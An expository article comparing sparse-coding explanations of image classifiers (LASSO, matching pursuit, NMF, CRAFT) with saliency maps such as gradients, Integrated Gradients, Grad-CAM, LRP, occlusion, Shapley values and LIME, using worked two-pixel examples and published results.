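# Sparse-coding explanations of image classifiers compared with saliency maps

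## Image classifiers, explanations after the fact, and sparse coding

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "parachute" or "red fox", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until it labels a large set of examples correctly. Because nobody writes down the rules that lead from pixels to label, the finished program gives a label without a reason. Saliency maps are meant to explain the label with a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the label. Sparse-coding methods rewrite the picture, or the network's internal response to it, as a sum of a few reusable parts and then measure how much each part mattered.

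ResNet50, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows two explanations of the mistake side by side. One is a heatmap, which marks the region that the label depended on but leaves the viewer to guess what went wrong there. The other consists of two named parts, with the location of each. The first part is "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and the second is "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow. The training photographs probably contained no astronaut's trousers, so the network responded to the astronaut's trousers as it would to a skier's.

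The method found two patterns in the network's internal activity. People labeled them "dirt" and "ski pants" after interpreting the image crops in which the patterns were strongest.

### Scores and kinds of explanation

A classifier f takes a picture x, represented as a list of pixel values, and outputs a list f(x) with one number, the class score, for each class. An explanation has to account for the score of a given class. Networks usually compute raw scores and then convert them into probabilities that add up to one. It matters which of these one explains, because a region with no effect on the raw "shovel" score can still raise the probability of "shovel" by lowering the raw score of "astronaut".

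A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output after the fact, without changing or retraining the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining the analysis of tissue images, contrasts this with intrinsic explanation, where the explanation is part of the model's computation. For instance, a concept-bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-chosen concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The taxonomy also separates local explanations, which concern one image, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour across a collection of images.

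Explanation methods also differ in the access they need. Model-agnostic methods treat the network as a black box, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) puts it. They change the input and record the output, so they work on any model whatever its internal structure. White-box methods need access to the network's internals, either its activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to the score) or its gradients (the rates at which the score changes as those numbers change). Outsiders often cannot get this access to a deployed model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this limits all work on internal mechanisms.

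These choices are independent, and the two explanations of the astronaut image combine them differently. RISE produced the heatmap by perturbing the image and measuring how the score changed, so the heatmap is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. The list of parts is also post-hoc, but it requires the network's activations. It is both global and local because the method extracts parts from many images of a class, then looks for them in a single photograph.

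### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language models, uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to humans and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Its clearest example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which learns to produce sentences that sound like good reasons, though nothing ties them to the computation behind the decision. The paper also describes a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

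The ski pants seem a plausible explanation for the "shovel" score, which makes them easy to accept without testing. The test is to remove the ski-pants part from the network's activity and see whether the score falls. A heatmap that neatly outlines the astronaut deserves the same suspicion. Even a correct heatmap gives only a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues observe that such methods show which inputs matter for a prediction but not how the network represents and uses them.

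Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they use proxies such as deletion tests, and a method can pass one test but fail another. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Building a picture from atoms

Sparse coding starts from a stock of reusable parts. Each part is an atom, and the whole stock is the dictionary. An atom has the same format as the data: if the data are pictures of 256 pixels, each atom is also a list of 256 numbers and can be displayed as a small picture. To describe a given picture x, one looks for coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on, one per atom, such that

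x ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K

where d₁ to d_K are the K atoms of the dictionary. The list of coefficients is the code. It is sparse when most of them are zero. Whatever remains of the picture after subtracting the weighted atoms is the residual.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares five sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to turn data into a sparse code and back. Each learned a dictionary of 1,000 atoms from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a target of about ten atoms per digit. The most frequently used atoms looked like pen strokes in four of the autoencoders and like entire digits in the fifth. Since the data were the same, what counted as a "part" of a digit depended on the coding method as well as on the digits.

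Learning atoms from pictures goes back to 1996. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes, rewarding only accurate reconstruction and sparse codes. Most of the atoms were small oriented patterns, each confined to one location and one scale, much like the patterns that activate simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Until then, signal processing had mostly relied on predefined dictionaries such as wavelets, according to Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*.

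A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, count only the effective dimensions of the input. An overcomplete dictionary can hold a greater variety of atoms, such as an edge at many slightly different angles. But the same picture then has infinitely many exact codes, so one needs a rule for choosing among them.

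### The LASSO objective

The natural rule would be to use as few atoms as possible. Unfortunately the search for the best small subset is NP-hard for a general dictionary, which means that no known method avoids an explosion in running time as the dictionary grows. The usual way out is to charge for the size of the coefficients instead of their number. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, state the resulting problem in its standard form, the LASSO objective. Choose the coefficients that minimise

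½ ‖x − Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The first term measures reconstruction error as half the sum of the squared residuals over all pixels. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by λ, a positive number that the user sets. A larger λ generally gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction, although Mairal and colleagues show cases in which raising λ makes the code slightly denser.

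An absolute-value penalty can make coefficients exactly zero because it pushes each one towards zero with constant force λ, however small the coefficient already is. Suppose a single atom would have coefficient β without the penalty. If β is no larger than λ in size, the penalty sets the coefficient to zero; otherwise it moves the coefficient λ closer to zero. A squared penalty pushes less as the coefficient shrinks, so it never removes an atom from the list. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the absolute-value penalty gives a coefficient of 0, while the squared penalty, (λ/2)α² for a coefficient α, gives 0.045.

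Doubling the length of an atom halves the coefficient it needs, which lowers the penalty without making the code any simpler. Hoyer points out in *Non-negative sparse coding* that when the atoms are learned, this rescaling can cancel the penalty altogether. A common remedy is to fix every atom at length 1.

### A picture with two pixels

The smallest useful example has two pixels, both lit, so x = (1, 1). The dictionary has three atoms of length 1. The left-pixel atom is (1, 0), the right-pixel atom is (0, 1), and the diagonal atom is (0.707, 0.707), which lights both pixels equally. The dictionary is overcomplete because it has more atoms than there are pixels.

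One exact code uses the two single-pixel atoms with a coefficient of 1 each, so its absolute coefficients sum to 2. Another uses only the diagonal atom, with a coefficient of 1.41 because 1.41 × 0.707 = 1, so its sum is 1.41. Mixtures of the two are also exact, and their sums fall in between because each unit of coefficient on the diagonal atom lowers the sum by 0.41. The diagonal atom alone therefore has the smallest sum of any exact code.

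LASSO allows an inexact code. With λ = 0.1, allowing a small error can lower the total by making the coefficient smaller, as this comparison shows.

| Code | Half the squared error | Sum of absolute coefficients | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1, right 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.200 |
| Left 0.9, right 0.9 | 0.010 | 1.8 | 0.190 |
| Diagonal 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| Diagonal 1.31 | 0.005 | 1.31 | 0.136 |

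The last row is the optimum. The coefficient has shrunk by exactly λ, from 1.41 to 1.31, and the reconstruction is about 0.93 at each pixel, leaving a residual of about 0.07. Mairal and colleagues derive optimality conditions that can be used to check this result. They depend on the dot product of each atom with the residual, which is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. For an atom in use, the dot product must equal λ in size and have the same sign as the atom's coefficient. For an unused atom, it must not exceed λ in size. The dot product is 0.1 for the diagonal atom and 0.07 for each single-pixel atom, so the code satisfies both conditions.

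The shrinkage affects the explanation because the coefficient of 1.31 understates how much of the atom the picture contains, and the reconstruction lacks 0.07 per pixel that the classifier received. Schnake and colleagues caution that a classifier given the reconstruction instead of the original may change its prediction, and even the strategy it uses to reach it.

The classifier played no part in this calculation. Sparse coding fixes the parts an explanation can use without using any information about what the network computes. LASSO chose the diagonal atom because it describes the picture compactly. If the classifier read only the left pixel, the code would still contain a single part, "both pixels lit", and any explanation in terms of that code would have to credit the score to that part.

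### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit finds a sparse code greedily, without solving the LASSO problem. In the procedure Costa and colleagues describe, the residual starts as the whole image. The algorithm compares the residual with every atom, selects the best match, and gives it the coefficient that removes as much of the residual as that atom can. It subtracts this contribution and repeats the search on what is left. The residual never grows, and the user stops after a fixed number of atoms or when the error is small enough.

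The algorithm needs one step on the picture (1, 1). Each single-pixel atom has a match of 1 and the diagonal atom has a match of 1.41, so the algorithm takes the diagonal atom at full strength and leaves no residual. It has no λ, so it does not shrink the coefficient.

The two methods can also find different parts in the same picture. If the right pixel is dimmed so that x = (1, 0.2), matching pursuit now starts with the left-pixel atom, which has a match of 1 compared with 0.85 for the diagonal atom. It then picks the right-pixel atom to account for the remaining 0.2. LASSO with λ = 0.1 instead combines the left-pixel atom (0.74) with the diagonal atom (0.22). Both codes describe the picture well with two atoms, but the first lists the left and right pixels separately, while the second lists the left pixel plus a little of both. The list of parts therefore depends partly on the algorithm,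 even when the dictionary is fixed.

### Parts that only add up

LASSO coefficients can be negative, which can make a code hard to interpret. If the dictionary lacked the left-pixel atom, the only exact code for the picture (1, 0) would be 1.41 of the diagonal atom minus 1 of the right-pixel atom, which lights both pixels and then darkens the right one. Hoyer notes that such cancelling conflicts with the intuitive idea of combining parts to form a whole.

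Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules it out. It takes many data items at once, arranged as the columns of a table X with no negative entries, and looks for a dictionary D and a table of codes Z that minimise

½ ‖X − DZ‖², with every entry of D and Z at least zero

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) learns the atoms together with the codes, typically by improving one while holding the other fixed. The dictionary usually has far fewer atoms than the data has dimensions, so it is not overcomplete. In the best-known early result, Lee and Seung applied NMF to photographs of faces and obtained atoms that resembled lips, noses and eyes.

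The NMF objective does not penalize using many atoms. NMF codes usually turn out sparse anyway, but *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* calls this a side effect that the user cannot control, and adds that the method does not always find parts. Hoyer had already shown why, using 3-by-3-pixel images composed from ten known patterns: six single bars and four double bars. With six atoms, NMF recovered the single bars. With ten, it failed to recover even all six single bars. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six atoms already reconstruct every image perfectly, and a separate atom for the double bar does not lower the objective. When Hoyer added a LASSO-style penalty on the coefficients, the method recovered all ten patterns.

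### Coding the image or the network's activations

In these methods, the list of numbers x can be the picture itself, in which case the atoms are strokes, edges or textures that one can look at. It can also be the activations of a hidden layer, and then each atom is a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern of activity across the layer. Fel and colleagues used NMF to obtain atoms of this second kind, including the astronaut's "dirt" and "ski pants". NMF suits layers whose activations are never negative, as in the many networks that replace negative values with zero.

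Sparse coding of activations assumes that they can be described as a sum of parts, which is less obvious than it is for strokes on paper. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes* with generated images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. In a vision transformer, a common type of image network, the activations for the first two images added up to roughly the activations for the combined one. Adding the pixels of the two images only gives a blurred double exposure. Across ten such examples, the agreement was statistically significant for the activations (p < 0.00001) but not for the pixels (p ≈ 0.88). The sample is small, but the results fit the assumption.

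A direction in activation space has no visual appearance, so someone must work out what it represents, and it may not be anything a person would recognise. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may contain reusable units of information with no natural human description. Atoms in the image avoid part of this difficulty. They also stay the same when the classifier changes, so Schnake and colleagues prefer them for comparing the strategies of different networks.

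## Saliency maps computed from gradients

A saliency map depends on the classifier from the start, unlike a sparse code of the image. The oldest kind uses the gradient of the class score, which has one slope for each pixel. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. There the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image one can approximate it by a linear function whose weights are the slopes of the score at that image:

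wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The map shows the size of each slope without its sign. A pixel in a colour image has three slopes, one per colour channel, and the map shows the largest. A bright spot means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The method rests on the assumption that local slope measures importance, but a pixel with a large slope may have contributed little to the present score.

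Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge and reached an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations as well as labels. The gradients therefore tend to be large on the object. This makes the maps plausible, but it is only weak evidence that they are faithful to the network, which may also rely on the background.

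Dropping the sign hides another assumption, that single pixels are meaningful units. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that brightening the pixels of a white ball on a dark background raises the "ball" score, while brightening those of a dark ball on a bright background lowers it. The network responds to contrast across many pixels, which one number per pixel cannot express.

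### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, giving wᵢxᵢ. In a linear classifier, these products and the constant b add up to the score, so each product is its pixel's exact contribution. The resulting map is meant to show how much each pixel added to the score, whereas the plain gradient shows only how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues point out two drawbacks of multiplying the gradient by the pixel values. A pixel with value 0 always scores 0, so if black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. The products also tend to look sharper than the gradient alone, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph.

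Saliency maps made from the gradient, or from the gradient multiplied by the input, can be blank even when the classifier's score is at its maximum. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this problem, called saturation, with the function f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), which adds two pixel values and caps the sum at 1. When both pixels are 1, their sum is 2, so a small change to either pixel leaves the score at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both pixels, and so is its product with each pixel value.

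Gradients can also overstate how much an input contributes to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01 the unit outputs only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns x a contribution of 10.01. When x is just below 10, the assigned contribution is zero.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps usually look speckled, with isolated bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues followed the slopes for one pixel while moving the whole image towards a copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the slopes fluctuated sharply. They concluded that a local average would mean more than the slope at one exact point. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

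M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 10–20% of the brightness range and about 50 copies worked well. If a pixel is bright in the resulting map, the score is sensitive to that pixel across images similar to the original.

The evidence for the improvement was that the maps of 200 images looked more coherent. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network computes, in which case averaging removes true information. The method also adds noise of its own, because some noisy pixels fall outside the valid brightness range, where the network has had no training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts this part of the noise at up to 12.62%.

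SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.2, the gradient is nonzero only if the noise lowers the sum of the two pixels by more than 1. That happens in about one in 5,000 noisy copies, so a map averaged over 50 copies will almost always stay blank.

### Integrated Gradients

The slopes at (1, 1) are zero, but they were not zero on the way there. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, collects slopes along a path. The user picks a reference input x′ to stand for absence, typically a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the pixel has moved:

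IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The path from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the pictures (t, t), with scores min(2t, 1). The score's slope with respect to each pixel is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Each pixel changes by 1, so it receives an attribution of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the score of the image and that of the reference. This property, completeness, holds for every reference and for nearly every network in use:

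Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since slopes multiplied by small steps add up to the total rise. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and if the attributions' total differs from the score difference by more than about 5%, the user should add points.

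Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. A path that lights the left pixel and then the right gives the left pixel 1 and the right pixel 0, which also satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also meet this requirement but divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division to another seems "somewhat subjective".

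### What counts as absent

The result also depends on the reference. These are the attributions for the same picture and classifier with three different references:

| Reference | Score of the reference | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), black | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0), left pixel half lit | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0.5), grey | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations are complete. The map is blank again with the grey reference because that reference already gets the full score, so there is no difference in score to explain.

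Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and carries no signal, and they chose black for object recognition. But objects can also be black. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the attributions computed with a black reference do not separate being important from being different from zero. The average of all ImageNet pictures is not neutral either, because it is a uniform grey image unlike any photograph. The straight path from black to the image also starts with very dark versions of the image, for which training has not constrained the gradients.

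*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how the choice of reference image affects results on 500 ImageNet pictures with the network ResNet18. It used DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black reference, 0.272 with the average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight path of Integrated Gradients with one that runs from coarse structure to fine detail, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with the same references. With a blurred reference, Integrated Gradients came within 0.01 of the new method, so a comparison that uses only black would mostly reflect the choice of reference.

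Several methods replace the single reference. Expected Gradients averages the attributions over many references drawn from the data, which makes the results more stable according to *FRInGe* (2026). *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues against counting every reference equally, because a reference that works for one image may fail for another, and proposes weights that depend on the image. For tissue slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the reference for a tumour slide from slides without tumours.

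A tumour-free reference shows how this slide differs from healthy tissue, while a black one shows how it differs from an empty picture. No theory determines which reference to use. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids single pixels by working at a late layer of the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of feature maps. Each feature map Aₖ is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. The method computes the gradient of the raw class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, then averages the gradient over the Z cells of each map to obtain one weight per pattern:

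αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The weighted feature maps add up to a heatmap, which the user enlarges to the size of the picture. The heatmap is bright where patterns that favour the class are active. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that count against the class, because these often belong to other objects.

Mapping the heatmap back onto the image assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid reflects the top left of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that convolutional layers preserve position and that the last of these layers offers the best compromise between meaning and location. However, the heatmap is coarse. In VGG-16, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a standard 224-pixel image. The heatmap can show where a cat is, but not whether its stripes or its ears led the network to classify it as a "tiger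 cat".

To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. The combined picture showed stripes and pointed ears. But on a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both classes. The fine detail in the combined picture therefore comes from a map that hardly depends on the class. Researchers test whether such maps depend on training at all by randomising the network's weights.

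The averaging also loses information. If a pattern raises the score in one cell and lowers it equally in another, its weight is zero and it disappears from the heatmap. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying activations and gradients cell by cell.

### Current practice with vision transformers

Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and represent each by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A common model, ViT-B/16, has a 14 by 14 grid of patches, so its patch-level maps are as coarse as those from VGG-16. One can apply Grad-CAM to these models by treating the tokens as grid cells.

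Another approach uses the network's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Attention rollout combines these weights across all layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output. It uses no gradient or class, so the map is the same for every label. Gradient-weighted rollout makes the map class-specific by combining the attention weights with gradients of the class score. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used both methods on photographs of birds. They considered the class-independent maps informative there because each photograph contains a single labelled bird.

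In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in the order given by each map and measured the model's average remaining confidence, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted rollout both scored 0.336. HiResCAM uses a more careful formula than Grad-CAM but did worse in this test, scoring 0.417. A random order scored 0.512.

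Poolpol and colleagues then averaged each method's maps over the classes. Grad-CAM worsened to 0.475 and the gradient-weighted rollout to 0.409, about the same as plain attention rollout at 0.413. Much of the advantage seems to come from computing the map for a specific class, although the averaged versions also treated negative gradients differently. The study covers one network, which labelled only 57% of the test scans correctly.

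### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does without slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity called relevance and hand it back through the network, layer by layer. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, which is the input's activation aᵢ times the connection weight wᵢⱼ:

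Rᵢ₍ⱼ₎ = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ

Here Rᵢ₍ⱼ₎ is the share of neuron j's relevance that input i receives. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of its shares. The conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to sum to the class score, so the map divides the score among the pixels. Positive values mark evidence for the class, and negative values mark evidence against it.

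Conservation alone leaves a great deal open, as the two-pixel classifier shows. One network that computes it has two hidden neurons, u = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and outputs u − v. At (1, 1), u is 2 and v is 1. The score of 1 goes back in proportion to the contributions 2 and −1, so u receives 2 and v receives −1. Neuron u passes 1 to each pixel. What v passes on depends on how one treats the constant −1 inside it:

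- If the constant takes a share like any other input, each pixel receives −1 from v and ends with 0. The constant keeps the whole score.
- If the constant takes no share, each pixel receives −0.5 from v and ends with 0.5.

The blank result follows from an equivalence shown in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). In piecewise linear networks, basic LRP with bias terms included gives the same result as gradient times input, so it also suffers from saturation. Bach and colleagues offer other versions of LRP. One adds a small number to the denominator to keep relevance from becoming very large when the contributions nearly cancel, but this number absorbs part of the relevance. Another handles positive and negative contributions separately, with weights that the user sets.

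Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, and LRP violates this. The two-pixel classifier can also be written as 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) is a single hidden neuron. At (1, 1), h is zero, so it contributes nothing and passes nothing back to the pixels, even when constants receive no share of the attribution. LRP therefore assigns each pixel 0 in this network and 0.5 in the earlier one.

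DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) propagates differences from a reference input backward through the network, instead of activations. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), h falls from 1 to 0, which raises the score by 1, and DeepLIFT credits each pixel with half of this increase. It thus handles saturation in a single backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens. However, DeepLIFT also needs a reference, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that its results can differ between equivalent networks.

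### Maps that change when the picture seems not to

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without being noticeable to a person or changing the classifier's label. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet pictures. In one picture, correctly labelled "trailer truck", they moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it.

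Random noise alone can change the ranking of individual pixels. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. The overall shape of the maps changed little under random noise, so it is safer to rely on broad regions than on particular pixels. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

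Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Starting from an image x with network output g(x), they adjusted a copy x̃ to minimise

‖map(x̃) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second, weighted by γ, keeps the classifier's output close to its original value. They used this attack to give a picture of a dog the map of a cat. They ran it on 100 pictures for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. The predicted label stayed the same for every picture, and the typical change in the output was about 0.001.

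Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the gradient can change while the score stays the same. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient. They prove that the gradient's direction can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Most networks use the function max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, where the curvature has no limit.

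Dombrowski and colleagues counter this manipulation by rounding off the kinks while computing the map. They replace max(0, z) with (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}), which becomes smoother as β gets smaller, and leave the classifier unchanged. The smoothed function restored the original maps of manipulated pictures. SmoothGrad protected the maps about equally well but needed 10 to 50 passes instead of one. Both defences make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

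Rounding makes the map less faithful, because the map now describes a smoother network than the one that produced the label. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each original map correctly recorded the slopes at its own image, and that the maps were fragile because the network's slopes changed so quickly. Training the network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs can also reduce this fragility. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) describes the clearer gradient maps of networks trained this way. However, retraining produces a different classifier and leaves the old one's decisions unexplained.

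## Saliency maps computed by changing the image

Perturbation methods hide part of the image, run the classifier again and record the new class score. These are large changes, whereas a gradient describes how the score responds to very small changes in the pixels. Most perturbation methods are model-agnostic. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), they differ in how they remove part of the input, which model output they examine and how they summarise the resulting changes.

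### Occlusion

The simplest method slides a square over the picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The importance of a region R is the drop in the score when a replacement value r covers it:

Occ(R) = f(x) − f(x with R set to r)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". Covering the face but leaving the ball visible changed the top label to "tennis ball". The test can also correct a guess based on the network's internals. In a picture of a car, the strongest pattern in a late layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but the score was most sensitive to the wheel.

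Occlusion rests on the assumption that a region matters only if hiding it alone lowers the score. This assumption fails for the two-pixel classifier f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). At (1, 1), setting either pixel alone to 0 leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to both pixels, although hiding both would lower the score to 0. The same problem occurs in a photograph of two dogs, because either dog can support the label "dog" when the other is hidden.

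Covering both pixels with one square would give the pair an importance of 1. The result therefore depends on the size of the square, and no size suits every picture. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the classifier to recognise it, while a large one covers several parts at once, so their importance can't be measured separately.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle redundancy by considering every combination of visible and hidden regions. Suppose that all regions start hidden and that one reveals them one at a time. Each region gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

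φᵢ = average over orders of [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

Here Sᵢ is the set of regions revealed before region i, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. In the two-pixel example, whichever pixel is revealed first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each pixel comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives 0.5. The credits in any order add up to the score of the full picture minus the score of the fully hidden picture, so Shapley values satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does.

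An exact calculation needs the score of every combination of regions, and n regions have 2ⁿ combinations. With 50 regions, that takes more than 10¹⁵ runs of the classifier. The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) credits this method in feature attribution to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to a 1960 study of voting in the US electoral college. Each order takes n + 1 runs and gives a new estimate for every region. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

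A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so v(S) depends on how the hidden regions are filled, which the definition leaves open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three choices: a fixed reference, content from other images, and content that is likely given the visible regions. The last two agree only when the regions are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph rarely are. Filling in likely content looks more natural, but it can give credit to a region that doesn't affect the classifier's output, because revealing that region changes what is likely in the regions still hidden.

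### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch random sets of superpixels off by turning them grey, and run the classifier on each altered picture. A list z records which superpixels are on (1) or off (0).
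3. Give each altered picture a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ with at most K nonzero superpixel weights, minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered picture.

The weight wⱼ is the importance of superpixel j. Ribeiro and colleagues use LASSO to select K superpixels, with K set to 10 for images. They then compute the weights by least squares, without the LASSO penalty, which would shrink them.

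LIME's result depends on σ. Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel picture is a superpixel and LIME uses all four combinations. Let q be the weight of a picture with one pixel off, so that the picture with both off has weight q². The fit then gives each pixel q/(1 + q). This equals the Shapley value, 0.5, when all the pictures have equal weight. It falls to 0.33 at q = 0.5 and approaches 0, the value occlusion gives, as q approaches 0. If K is 1, the fit has to drop one of the pixels, although the two are interchangeable.

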